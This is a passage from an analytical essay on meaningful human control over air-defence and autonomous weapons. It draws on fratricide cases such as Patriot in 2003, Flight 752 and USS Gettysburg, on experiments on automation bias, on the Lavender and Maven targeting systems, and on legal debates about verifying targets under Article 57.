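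Misclassification was also a major factor in the loss of the F/A-18. A reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries said that their screens showed nonexistent ballistic missiles and labelled US aircraft as ballistic missiles. Operators wondered whether what they saw was real. Their doubt was justified, but they had no quick way to check, and a real ballistic missile would have left them very little time to do so.

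The confusion affected pilots too. On 25 March, the pilot of an American F-16 realised that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He attacked the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran. All 176 people on board died. The unit was using a Tor-M1, a Russian short-range system mounted on a vehicle.

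Iran's civil aviation chief at first called a missile strike scientifically impossible. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards then said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. He said the air-defence network had warned the unit several times of incoming cruise missiles. According to Hajizadeh, the operator had about ten seconds to decide and tried to ask for permission to fire, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic.

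Hajizadeh acknowledged that the airliner was flying normally. One expert whom Bode and Watts cite argues that the operator should have known what it was from its speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor. However, the operator's screen may not have shown all of this. Units like this one are usually not connected to the national radar network, so the operator may have had no overall view of civilian traffic over the city. What the operator believed is also uncertain, because the account comes from the force that fired.

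It is also uncertain whether the system was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer would not have confused them. If they are right, a person misidentified the airliner.

It is hard for any rule about control to settle what an operator should do when a request for permission to fire goes unanswered. A rule to hold fire would have saved the 176 people who died, but under the same rule the operator would have let a cruise missile through. A commander who expects an attack may therefore prefer that operators be allowed to fire if they get no answer, even with an airport operating nearby.

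### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 that was returning to the nearby carrier Harry S. Truman after a mission against Houthi targets in Yemen. According to The Washington Times (2025), the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile and launched two missiles. They narrowly missed a second jet, and nobody suffered a major injury.

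Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes an F/A-18 pilot who was descending towards the carrier at night when he saw a missile rise into the sky. A jet coming in to land approaches the ships fast and loses height, and an attacking missile may do much the same. A crew looking only at the track may be unable to tell them apart, but it can if it knows that jets are due back. People on the carrier must have known that jets were returning, so the decisive fact was available a short distance away, as with the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

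*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation into USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 found a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reprinted, cites a lack of integrated training, in which units practise together. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that long deployments in the Red Sea had strained control-room crews.

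Commanders had the authority to stop the shot, and the Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. But by the time they saw what was about to happen, it was too late to use the code word.

### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, asked whether such failures reveal something general about air defence. They catalogued 28 systems used by at least 60 states. Eleven are short-range defences, 11 protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they described what it does by itself and how upgrades have changed this. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how far it outpaces a person.

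They combined the catalogue with case studies of Iran Air 655, Flight 752, the Patriot losses and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A Buk missile destroyed Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently working without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it, so the crew probably could not tell civilian from military aircraft.

Bode and Watts conclude that step-by-step upgrades have left operators with roles that are "minimal, but at the same time impossibly complex". The roles are minimal because the machine finds, tracks and ranks the targets, and in automatic mode the operator can only object. But to object usefully, the operator must know the machine's weaknesses, understand what is happening around it and have time to question its choice. Watching a machine may also dull the operator's awareness, which psychologists have studied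 in the laboratory.

The catalogue is good evidence that operators do less than they used to, though it relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. They also warn that armed forces may not use every automatic function they have bought and that rules of engagement are mostly secret.

How fast a system reacts is a poor guide to what its operators understand. Even when the response time is six seconds, an operator may have done most of the thinking earlier. For example, a ship's captain who has checked for an hour that no aircraft are nearby can switch on the automatic mode knowing a good deal about what it might hit. Conversely, Rogers had almost four minutes and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one, yet both got it wrong. The evidence that the operators' task is impossible comes almost entirely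 from the case studies.

### Judging by the failures

Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone wrong. All the crews they describe were in a tense situation and short of time or information. But crews who shoot down real missiles are usually under pressure and short of time too, so pressure and lack of time may not explain why some crews fail. To find out, researchers would need to compare the failures with correct engagements and correct decisions to hold fire, but nobody knows how many of these there were.

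The Patriot losses are a partial exception, because Bode and Watts give the total number of engagements. Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in that campaign, and two, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. The Army called this rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, a standard calculation puts the underlying rate between about 2 and 52 per cent. The figure also leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and spared. If, hypothetically, there were 10,000 of these, the batteries fired on about one friendly aircraft in 5,000. The 18 per cent rate is more relevant to control, because it measures how often the people who fired were wrong about their target.

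Air traffic figures give some idea of how many airliners crews left alone in the Persian Gulf. Fogarty reports that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week of July 1988, or about 92,000 a year at that rate. US warships had been escorting tankers in the Gulf for about a year and had shot down one airliner. However, what matters is how crews treated airliners that headed straight for a ship in the middle of a battle, and few of these flights can have done so.

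Counting only wrongful shots also leaves out failures to fire at a real attacker. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that his ship had been watching for an hour. The jet fired two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, which made the next mistake more likely to be a wrongful shot like Rogers's.

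Successes can also mislead. After the Gulf War of 1991, officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. They counted an interception if a Patriot missile exploded close enough to a Scud, even if it did not destroy the Scud. An investigation for Congress put the real figure below 9 per cent. But the Army trusted Patriot's automatic mode so much that, before the next war, it staffed its Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less.

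The failures still show that a crew can have working radar, a legal duty to identify its target and the power to hold fire, yet not know what it is shooting at. The near misses suggest that this isn't extremely rare, since the F-16 in 2003 and the second jet in 2024 would have been lost if events had gone slightly differently.

These cases don't show that automation is always the cause. The Vincennes crew trusted one another's spoken reports over accurate data from their system, so giving that data more weight might have saved the airliner. The same change could have made the Patriot crews' decisions worse, because their system was wrong. Bode and Watts recognise that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much, though in one passage they mistakenly say that the instruments on Vincennes showed the airliner descending.

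In both cases, the person deciding lacked an independent check. Rogers relied on reports that his adviser had not checked against the console. The Patriot crew had a computer's classification and an unanswered IFF query, but a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment would also have failed to answer. Asking for a second source of information therefore seems more useful than asking for more human involvement or less.

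### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts also claim that the use of air defences has changed what counts as acceptable human control. They define a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate, which people can follow without stating it. In their view, states have given operators a minor role in air defence for so long that they now regard this as normal. Such a norm would undermine the talks in Geneva, where diplomats are trying to agree on an explicit standard.

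Some of their evidence fits this claim. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley thinks it can mean little more in practice than having a "warm body" at the console. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control.

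The campaign's view has a simpler explanation. It pointed out that these systems target munitions and not people, work within tight limits and can be overridden. They have few wrong targets to hit, as on the empty sea, and someone who accepts limited awareness in those conditions need not accept it in a crowded airway.

Evidence that the standard has fallen would include governments citing air defence to justify weak control over other weapons, or accepting a role for operators that they had once rejected. Bode and Watts show only that machines have taken over more of the work. Their claim is also hard to disprove because the norm is supposed to be unspoken. The British government said in 2014 that a person authorises every release of a weapon, including from Phalanx. This could mean that the old standard survives, or that officials now accept authorisation that is only a formality.

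The response to Flight 752 is ambiguous in the same way. Iran's foreign minister blamed "human error", and Bode and Watts argue that such explanations shield the technology from scrutiny. They may be right, but it makes little sense to blame operators for not understanding a target unless they were expected to understand it. If they were, the official standard hasn't fallen, but armed forces are giving operators jobs in which they often can't meet it.

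### Patriot after 2003

The changes to Patriot after the losses of 2003 are a more direct test of this. Crews had to get specific permission from the air force's controlling authority before engaging. The people who control the airspace are more likely to know where friendly aircraft are, so the new rule gave crews the independent check they had lacked.

The check takes time, however. In the example where the crew sees a missile at 25 km and must engage it by 10 km, a 20-second call would leave the crew 30 seconds against the slower missile, and the faster one would pass the 10 km limit before the call ended. Hawley writes that the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

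So no single procedure suits both kinds of target. If a target might be an aircraft, the crew often has time to ask somebody else. The 2003 crews fired without asking, partly because their commanders had prepared them for missiles. With a ballistic missile, any check has to happen earlier, when commanders decide where friendly aircraft may fly and when to switch the battery to automatic.

The new rule about who must approve a shot counts against the strongest version of the claim about norms, since it shows that the US military did not accept the operators' role in 2003 as good enough. But the military did much less to improve what the operators at the console understood. Bode and Watts report that crews received only slightly longer training, of much the same kind as before. The Army Research Laboratory also planned a series of training tests to secure human control over Patriot, but they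 did not go as planned and led to no significant change in how the Army trains its crews.

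## Does supervising a machine or taking its advice reduce awareness?

A Patriot crew watches software find, track and classify targets, and may then have only seconds to accept or reject its conclusion. Both tasks can reduce a person's awareness. People who supervise a machine gradually lose track of what is happening, while those who take its advice may not look at the information they need, even when it is all in front of them.

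### Watching instead of doing

Someone who monitors a task tends to understand it less well than someone who performs it, and is slower to take over when the machine fails. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, a radar operator who used to classify every contact by hand might now watch software do it. Very little goes wrong, so the operator's attention drifts. The operator also thinks less about each contact, reading a label instead of comparing its speed, height and course to work out what it might be doing. The new display may also leave out the raw readings behind the label, which can give an early sign of trouble.

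If the software fails, the operator has to notice the failure, then work out what the software was doing and what the aircraft are doing before acting. By then, the operator may also be badly out of practice.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested in 1995 whether automation reduces awareness. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies a specialist's rules, and varied how much of the work it took over. Participants' awareness depended heavily on how much control they kept, and those with low awareness took longer to make decisions after the system failed. The loss was mainly in comprehension, since participants still perceived the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

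A delay of a few seconds matters little in a navigation exercise, but the crew facing the faster missile in the earlier example had only 11 seconds to decide, and catching up could take most of that time.

Operators can also lose track of what the machine is doing. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as one example. The crew may have set the aircraft to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, thinking they had set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

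Automation can also improve awareness by taking over work that distracts from the target. The F-16 pilot's computer works out when to release the bombs, and a pilot who did this by hand would have less attention for the radio. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined levels of control between manual and fully automatic as a way to keep operators involved. In a related simulation, a better division of work between person and computer improved performance and safety, in normal operation and after failures. The effect of automation therefore depends a good deal on which part of the task the person keeps. An air-defence operator who must identify each contact before the software ranks the threats will know more than one who only has a veto, although there may be no time for this against a fast missile.

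### When the machine answers first

Automation bias can affect an operator the first time a machine gives advice, not only after a long, dull shift. Because the machine offers an answer before the operator has formed one, the operator reads the evidence with that answer in mind, searches less for evidence against it, and may discount any they find. If they accept the answer and nobody discovers a mistake, they are likely to check less next time. The same habit can lead them to overlook a danger when the machine has not raised an alarm.

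If the software is right more often than the operator, it makes sense to follow it when they disagree. Following it becomes a bias when the operator ignores other available information that could show the software is wrong. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, points out in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that more reliable machines can make this bias worse, because people check them less.

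In 2004 the American engineer Mary Cummings reported a test of automation bias involving the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Her experiment used a rough prototype of software that helps a controller choose which missile to send to a new target while all the missiles keep flying. It showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. In another experiment, on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation more often when they were short of time, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. Using a tool more under time pressure could be sensible, so greater reliance on a machine is not by itself evidence of bias.

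A 2009 experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands used a friend-or-foe identification device for soldiers. The device reports "unknown" when it gets no reply from a transponder, so the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four participants identified targets in a simulation, with and without the device. The researchers varied the device's reliability and told only half of the participants what it was. The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

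Wang and colleagues' result suggests that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have done better if the Army had properly explained the software's fault, though the study's participants were not operating a missile battery in a war. According to Heller, other studies have found that warning operators to verify a machine's decisions does not prevent complacency. The two findings are compatible, because an operator can do more with a specific error rate than with a general reminder that machines make mistakes.

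### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would follow worthless advice from a machine. Participants in a simulated drone campaign were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

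| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Since the robot disagreed at random, participants in the second experiment would have been right in about 65 per cent of the disagreements if they had always ignored it, and in about 35 per cent if they had always given way. They were right in 41.3 per cent, which is much closer to the result of always giving way.

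People also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement meant nothing. A commander who asks an operator "are you sure?" after the machine has confirmed the target may therefore learn very little from the answer.

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. Making it look human had little effect. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked to them, and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. They changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent. On average, they rated it better at the task than themselves.

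However, people were less likely to change their answer if they had been right at first or had been confident. They were also less likely to change it if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble the way armed forces identify targets. It was a memory test, so participants could check the robot's advice only against what they remembered. A drone crew can usually look at the video again, ask an analyst or wait. The experiment therefore shows how readily uncertain people defer to a machine, but not whether they would ignore better evidence if they had it. It also did not include a human adviser for comparison, and participants might have deferred just as often to a colleague who sounded competent.

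### Do people trust machines more than colleagues?

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American security researchers, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or AI. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) describe the findings as mixed. Participants tended to trust people more than AI when both were highly trained, but preferred AI when both were poorly trained.

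People's reliance on AI advice also varied with their knowledge of AI. Those with the least experience of AI leaned slightly against its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too readily. This tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust the machine more without teaching them when it fails.

In other research that Shany and Shereshevsky summarise, people were more cautious about relying on AI. National security experts were less likely to start military action when AI, rather than human analysts, had assessed the intelligence. In a study of cyber conflict, users relied on AI more willingly when it assisted human intelligence work than when it was the only basis for a decision. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that nobody has yet thoroughly studied how far soldiers defer to AI.

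These results conflict with Holbrook's less than they seem to. A person can express distrust of AI in a survey about going to war and still follow its advice over their own uncertain memory. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found a similar gap between what people said and what they did, this time with military participants. Sixty-two US cadets (average age 19) worked for three months in a command-post simulation. A robot advised 41 of them, and a person with the same functions advised the other 21. At the end, each cadet chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, even if more civilians died.

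After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48 per cent) changed their choice. The shares were similar even though some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It also had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because someone asked them twice. The dilemma had no factually correct answer, so Tossell and colleagues show that a familiar robot can influence future officers' values, but not that it would make them misidentify a target.

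Heller describes an older experiment with a more realistic task. Naval officers who direct air defence on warships judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios, using radar emissions, flight schedules, radio messages and changes in height and speed. They gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusion and remembered more of it. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. This was confirmation bias rather than automation bias, but it suggests that military experience does not remove such biases. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that display design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

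The general tendency probably carries over from civilians to soldiers, but the percentages do not. Soldiers know their equipment and can ask colleagues, which should help, but they may be exhausted, frightened or under orders to hurry. Their training can also make things worse, as it did when Patriot crews learned to trust their system and fire early. A better experiment would test serving crews on their own equipment, occasionally show them false classifications, and compare how they respond when the same mistakes come from a human analyst.

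### Lavender

In April 2024 Israeli journalists, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that approving a target could take about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But the military does use AI tools to process intelligence when identifying targets, according to a statement it published in June 2024, which Shany and Shereshevsky cite. The dispute is therefore about what the software produces and how thoroughly people check it.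 Outsiders can't settle this without records of the approvals.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check was close to useless. Confirming that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the system has marked a woman. It cannot distinguish a militant from a teacher with a similar name or a similar pattern of phone calls. The approver would have approved most plausible wrong targets just as readily, and so would fail the test of whether they would have held fire. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) recounts a related warning from the State of Palestine at the UN talks in 2023 that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy". An approver who looks only at the target's sex would not correct this.

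A 20-second final check may be enough, though, if an analyst has already spent two days on the file and the commander only needs to confirm that nothing has changed. The length of the final check matters much less than whether anyone did a proper one earlier. The Israeli military says analysts do this earlier work, but the officers say analysts often did not.

Even if the reporting is right, it doesn't show how many civilian deaths the software caused. Shany and Shereshevsky list other possible causes of the high death toll in Gaza, including anger and vengeance, loose readings of the law, and militants' presence among civilians. The software could also have contributed simply by producing more targets than the army would otherwise have found.

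### Maven

US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System in targeting. It connects operators with sensors, weapons and algorithms, but it is not itself a weapon and is not tied to particular hardware. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, has called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran, according to JURIST. His company sells the system, so his remark is only weak evidence that Maven made a difference, and it doesn't show how carefully people used it.

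Outsiders would need to know what Maven proposed in Iran, what else its users could see, how long they took to decide and how often they rejected its proposals to judge the effect on awareness. Even then, a low rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the proposals were good or that nobody was checking them.

In the Minab strike, commanders reportedly ignored a targeting system's warnings about outdated records, when they might have done better to heed them. This would be the opposite of automation bias. People who want to get through a target list quickly can both accept a machine's proposals and dismiss its warnings, because either choice lets them move on to the next target.

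### What should follow from human limits?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can meaningfully control weapons that run on AI. Her 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, gives her own view, not the organisation's. Like Sharkey, she argues that people working with computers fall back on automatic reasoning, which ignores missing evidence. She adds that AI relies on data about the past and can't account for anything that nobody has recorded as data. Its users often can't see how it reached a result, so they can't predict when it will fail. The machine may also act within seconds, before they have time to think.

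Schwarz also argues that technology is more than a tool. Smartphones, for example, have changed what people expect of one another in ways that landlines never did. Similarly, software that predicts threats can create urgency, because its users feel they should act on a prediction before it is too late. A unit with a long list of suggested targets might start to judge its performance by how many it gets through.

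The experiments support her point about automatic reasoning, but she accepts that training and experience with a particular system might overcome it. Her doubt therefore rests mainly on people's inability to understand AI well enough to know when to distrust it. This argument is more convincing for a system that predicts who is a militant than for a gun that fires at fast objects approaching a ship, because the ship's crew can learn what triggers the gun. She wrote about the AI of 2018, and her claim that it handles changeable things such as friendship and enmity poorly may not hold for later systems. But better performance would not make a system easier to understand, and it could lead users to check the system less.

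Heller starts from the same human weaknesses but reaches the opposite conclusion. Critics of autonomous weapons, he argues, compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the result. They often cite a soldier who meets children playing with realistic toy guns, reads the fear on their mother's face and holds fire. Heller asks readers to imagine instead a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and who could easily mistake the mother's fear for anger. He also cites an experiment in which US military cadets saw brief images of men holding guns or tools. The cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing.

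Heller argues that a person supervising a weapon has the same weaknesses, plus overtrust, undertrust and fading attention. Because he thinks that during the battle "humans are the problem, not the solution", he would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term Cummings had used in 2019. Before the fighting, when they have time to think, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

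Heller is right that many critics idealise soldiers. In Kabul, Kunduz and the Persian Gulf, the people in control misread what they saw. But his comparison is uneven because it sets real soldiers against future machines, which he says will comply with the law better than people do, as "only a matter of time". Evidence that soldiers do a task badly does not show that a machine would do it better. Someone would have to show that for a particular weapon in a particular setting.

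Having time to think also helps less than Heller suggests. The Kabul cell had eight hours and still interpreted everything in light of its first suspicion. The commanders who approved the Minab strike were not in a firefight, but their information was years old. People who certify a weapon could overtrust it if it has performed well in tests. Heller makes a good case for more careful work before an attack, but this is no reason to do without a person who might later notice that the facts have changed.

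Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli legal scholars, object to weapons that no person can stop, even if machines would follow the law better than people. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can always choose to spare one, whereas an autonomous weapon would kill every combatant its instructions covered. Their main example is George Orwell, who once held fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell no longer saw him as a fascist but as a fellow human being.

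A common reply is that soldiers who can feel pity can also feel hatred, and Heller thinks the harm from hatred outweighs the good from pity. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this reply by valuing the freedom to choose, whatever the motive. But that freedom lets a soldier commit a massacre as well as show mercy, so they have to hold that it is worth some loss of life. They concede that a machine's better record could outweigh their objection.

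They don't extend it to systems that only recommend targets. They argue that officers who defer to the software still have the formal capacity to overrule it, even if automation bias makes this unlikely. Soldiers also act under pressure from comrades and superiors, and courts still hold them responsible for what they do.

This standard is much weaker than Article 36's, and it fits their own example badly. Orwell could choose to spare the man because he saw him running and holding up his trousers. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a name on a list is just as free to refuse, but sees nothing about the person that could be a reason to refuse.

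## What must be known in advance when the weapon picks its own target?

An officer who approves a name on a list knows who the intended target is, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon knows a target profile, an area and a period of time, not which object the weapon will strike or exactly when.

### What the user of a Harpy knows

Loitering munitions are small uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and wait over an area for a target. With many of them, an operator watches through a camera and chooses the target. Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars, chooses its target without an operator. Sari, citing the manufacturer's account, explains that the user programs an area before launch, and the Harpy compares each radar signal it picks up there with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. When it finds a match, it dives onto the radar and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting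 before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

The Harpy's user doesn't need to know where any radar is, but must know which radars are in the weapon's library and whether anyone other than the enemy uses them, since a neutral neighbour may have bought the same model. The user also needs to know what stands near the places where a radar might be, because the Harpy follows the radar's signal, which is the same whether the radar is in a desert or beside a clinic.

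Sari puts the Harpy at the cautious end of what autonomous weapons can do, because the feature it searches for, the transmissions of an enemy air-defence radar, is also what makes its target lawful. His harder example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. Normally the aircrew chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari imagines a weapon with similar abilities that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would have to classify every vehicle it detects, rank the ones that match and choose among them.

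This weapon relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally important ones. A long tube on a tracked chassis may be a gun or a drilling rig. The user therefore needs to know how often the target profile is wrong in surroundings like those below the weapon, and a trial on a range with no farm or building machinery would not show this. Sari adds that if the weapon adjusts its profiles as it learns, it may begin to change the category of lawful targets that people gave it. The user's knowledge would then be out of date, even if nothing on the ground had changed.

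### A larger area and a longer wait

Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a user has less control when the area is larger and the operation is longer. Commanders control a weapon's effects by predicting them, and their predictions depend on the surroundings as much as on the weapon. A larger area contains more that the commander doesn't know about. Over a longer period, people and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change.

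The condition about complexity matters because a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a few streets. Article 36 also assumes that the weapon operates independently. If somebody keeps checking the area and can call the weapon off, the relevant period starts at the last check rather than at launch.

A simple model shows how fast the uncertainty can grow. Suppose that civilian objects matching the target profile turn up at a constant rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, which is one in each square kilometre every 50 hours. Then:

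chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−rate × area × time)

| Area | Time | Expected number of matching civilian objects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square km | 30 minutes | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 square km | 4 hours | 0.08 | 8% |
| 25 square km | 30 minutes | 0.5 × 25 × 0.02 = 0.25 | 22% |
| 25 square km | 4 hours | 2 | 86% |

The rate is invented for illustration. The model assumes that the user has checked that no matching civilian object is in the area at the start. After that, such objects appear independently of one another, at the same average rate everywhere and at every hour. The weapon searches the whole area throughout, the user receives no new information, and nobody intervenes.

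Real traffic is less regular. If the same number of vehicles arrived in convoys of ten, the chance of meeting any of them in the largest operation would fall from 86 to 18 per cent, but a weapon that met a convoy would have ten civilian vehicles in view at once. The rate of encounters also depends on how complex the environment is. On a quiet sea where the rate was 200 times lower, a user could search 25 square kilometres for four hours with the same 1 per cent chance of an encounter as in the smallest operation on land.

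The table gives the chance that a civilian object is present, which is higher than the chance that a weapon with one warhead hits it. Suppose military vehicles that match the profile turn up nine times as often as civilian ones, and the weapon strikes the first match it finds. In the smallest operation, the chance of striking a civilian object is still about 1 per cent. In the largest, it levels off at about 10 per cent, because the weapon will almost certainly find a match and one match in ten is civilian. The chance can rise above 10 per cent if the weapon can attack repeatedly, so the number of engagements matters as well as the area and the time.

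Keeping an operation small also limits the risk when users misjudge the area. If civilian objects turn up five times as often as the user believes, the chance of encountering at least one rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent in the smallest operation, and from 86 per cent to near certainty in the largest. But under the same assumptions, the smallest operation has only about a 9 per cent chance of finding a military target. Commanders who don't know where their targets are will therefore want a larger area and more time, although they are also the least able to predict what the weapon will find.

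### Can anyone verify a target before the weapon finds it?

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, which means everything practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. In the 1970s governments rejected a stricter draft that would have required attackers to ensure they had identified their targets correctly. An attacker who makes every practicable check and is still wrong has therefore not broken this rule.

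Governments disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds that Norway's military manual permits an attack if this is more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, which excludes mere speculation.

Sari argues that nobody can complete the duty of verification when switching on an autonomous weapon. The duty concerns the particular person or object that the attack will hit, not the category it belongs to. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that an object the sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. When the user activates the weapon, there is no particular object or person to classify yet, so the duty continues until the weapon has found its target.

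He makes the same argument about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can compare the two without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon sends back what its sensors show and a person decides, which costs time.
- The machine makes the comparison, which Sari thinks is beyond current systems.
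- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects civilians nearby, which makes it much less useful.

The last method also depends on sensors that can detect civilians. A weapon that only listens for radar signals would not notice the clinic.

The ICRC takes a different view of when the law requires these judgements. As Sari reports its position, only people may decide whether an attack is lawful, and they must decide before activation because nobody intervenes afterwards. On this view, the attack begins when the user switches the weapon on. The user must judge then whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it operates, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration because nobody could make such a judgement without them.

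Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of the law of war, also thinks limits set beforehand can be enough, but he gives the machine a larger role. In the passage Sari cites, he accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them.

Sari replies to the ICRC that if only people may make legal assessments, and no person can assess an object that nobody has found, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. Sari therefore rejects the premise that only people may make legal assessments. He reads Article 57 as putting the duty on people without requiring them to carry out every step themselves, so a machine may carry out the other steps if it does them well enough.

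The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows, because general knowledge about an area can sometimes be enough to verify a particular target. If a navy has confirmed that every vessel in a closed bay is an enemy warship, and nothing else can enter within half an hour, it has verified whichever ship the weapon hits. But the navy has then more or less chosen the targets itself, so the answer works best when the weapon has the least to decide. In a town or on a busy road, some doubt always remains, and the user has to rely on the machine to distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

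Sari's position also has a weakness. He accepts that, other things being equal, the law requires people to check a target if they could do so more reliably than the machine and it is feasible. But he would allow a machine to do all the verifying if it is good enough and a human check would take so long that the military advantage disappeared. Feasibility depends partly on which weapons an army has bought. An army that buys weapons without a data link makes later human checks impossible, and could then argue that the law doesn't require them. To prevent this, any assessment of feasibility would have to cover the choice of weapon as well as its use.

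In practice both views require similar knowledge before launch. The user must know how reliably the profile picks out lawful targets in that place, whether the machine's matching counts as verification or only carries out a judgement the user has already made. The views differ on whether the duty continues after launch. If it does, as Sari argues, there is a legal reason to keep someone watching wherever feasible.

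### What the rules require users to know

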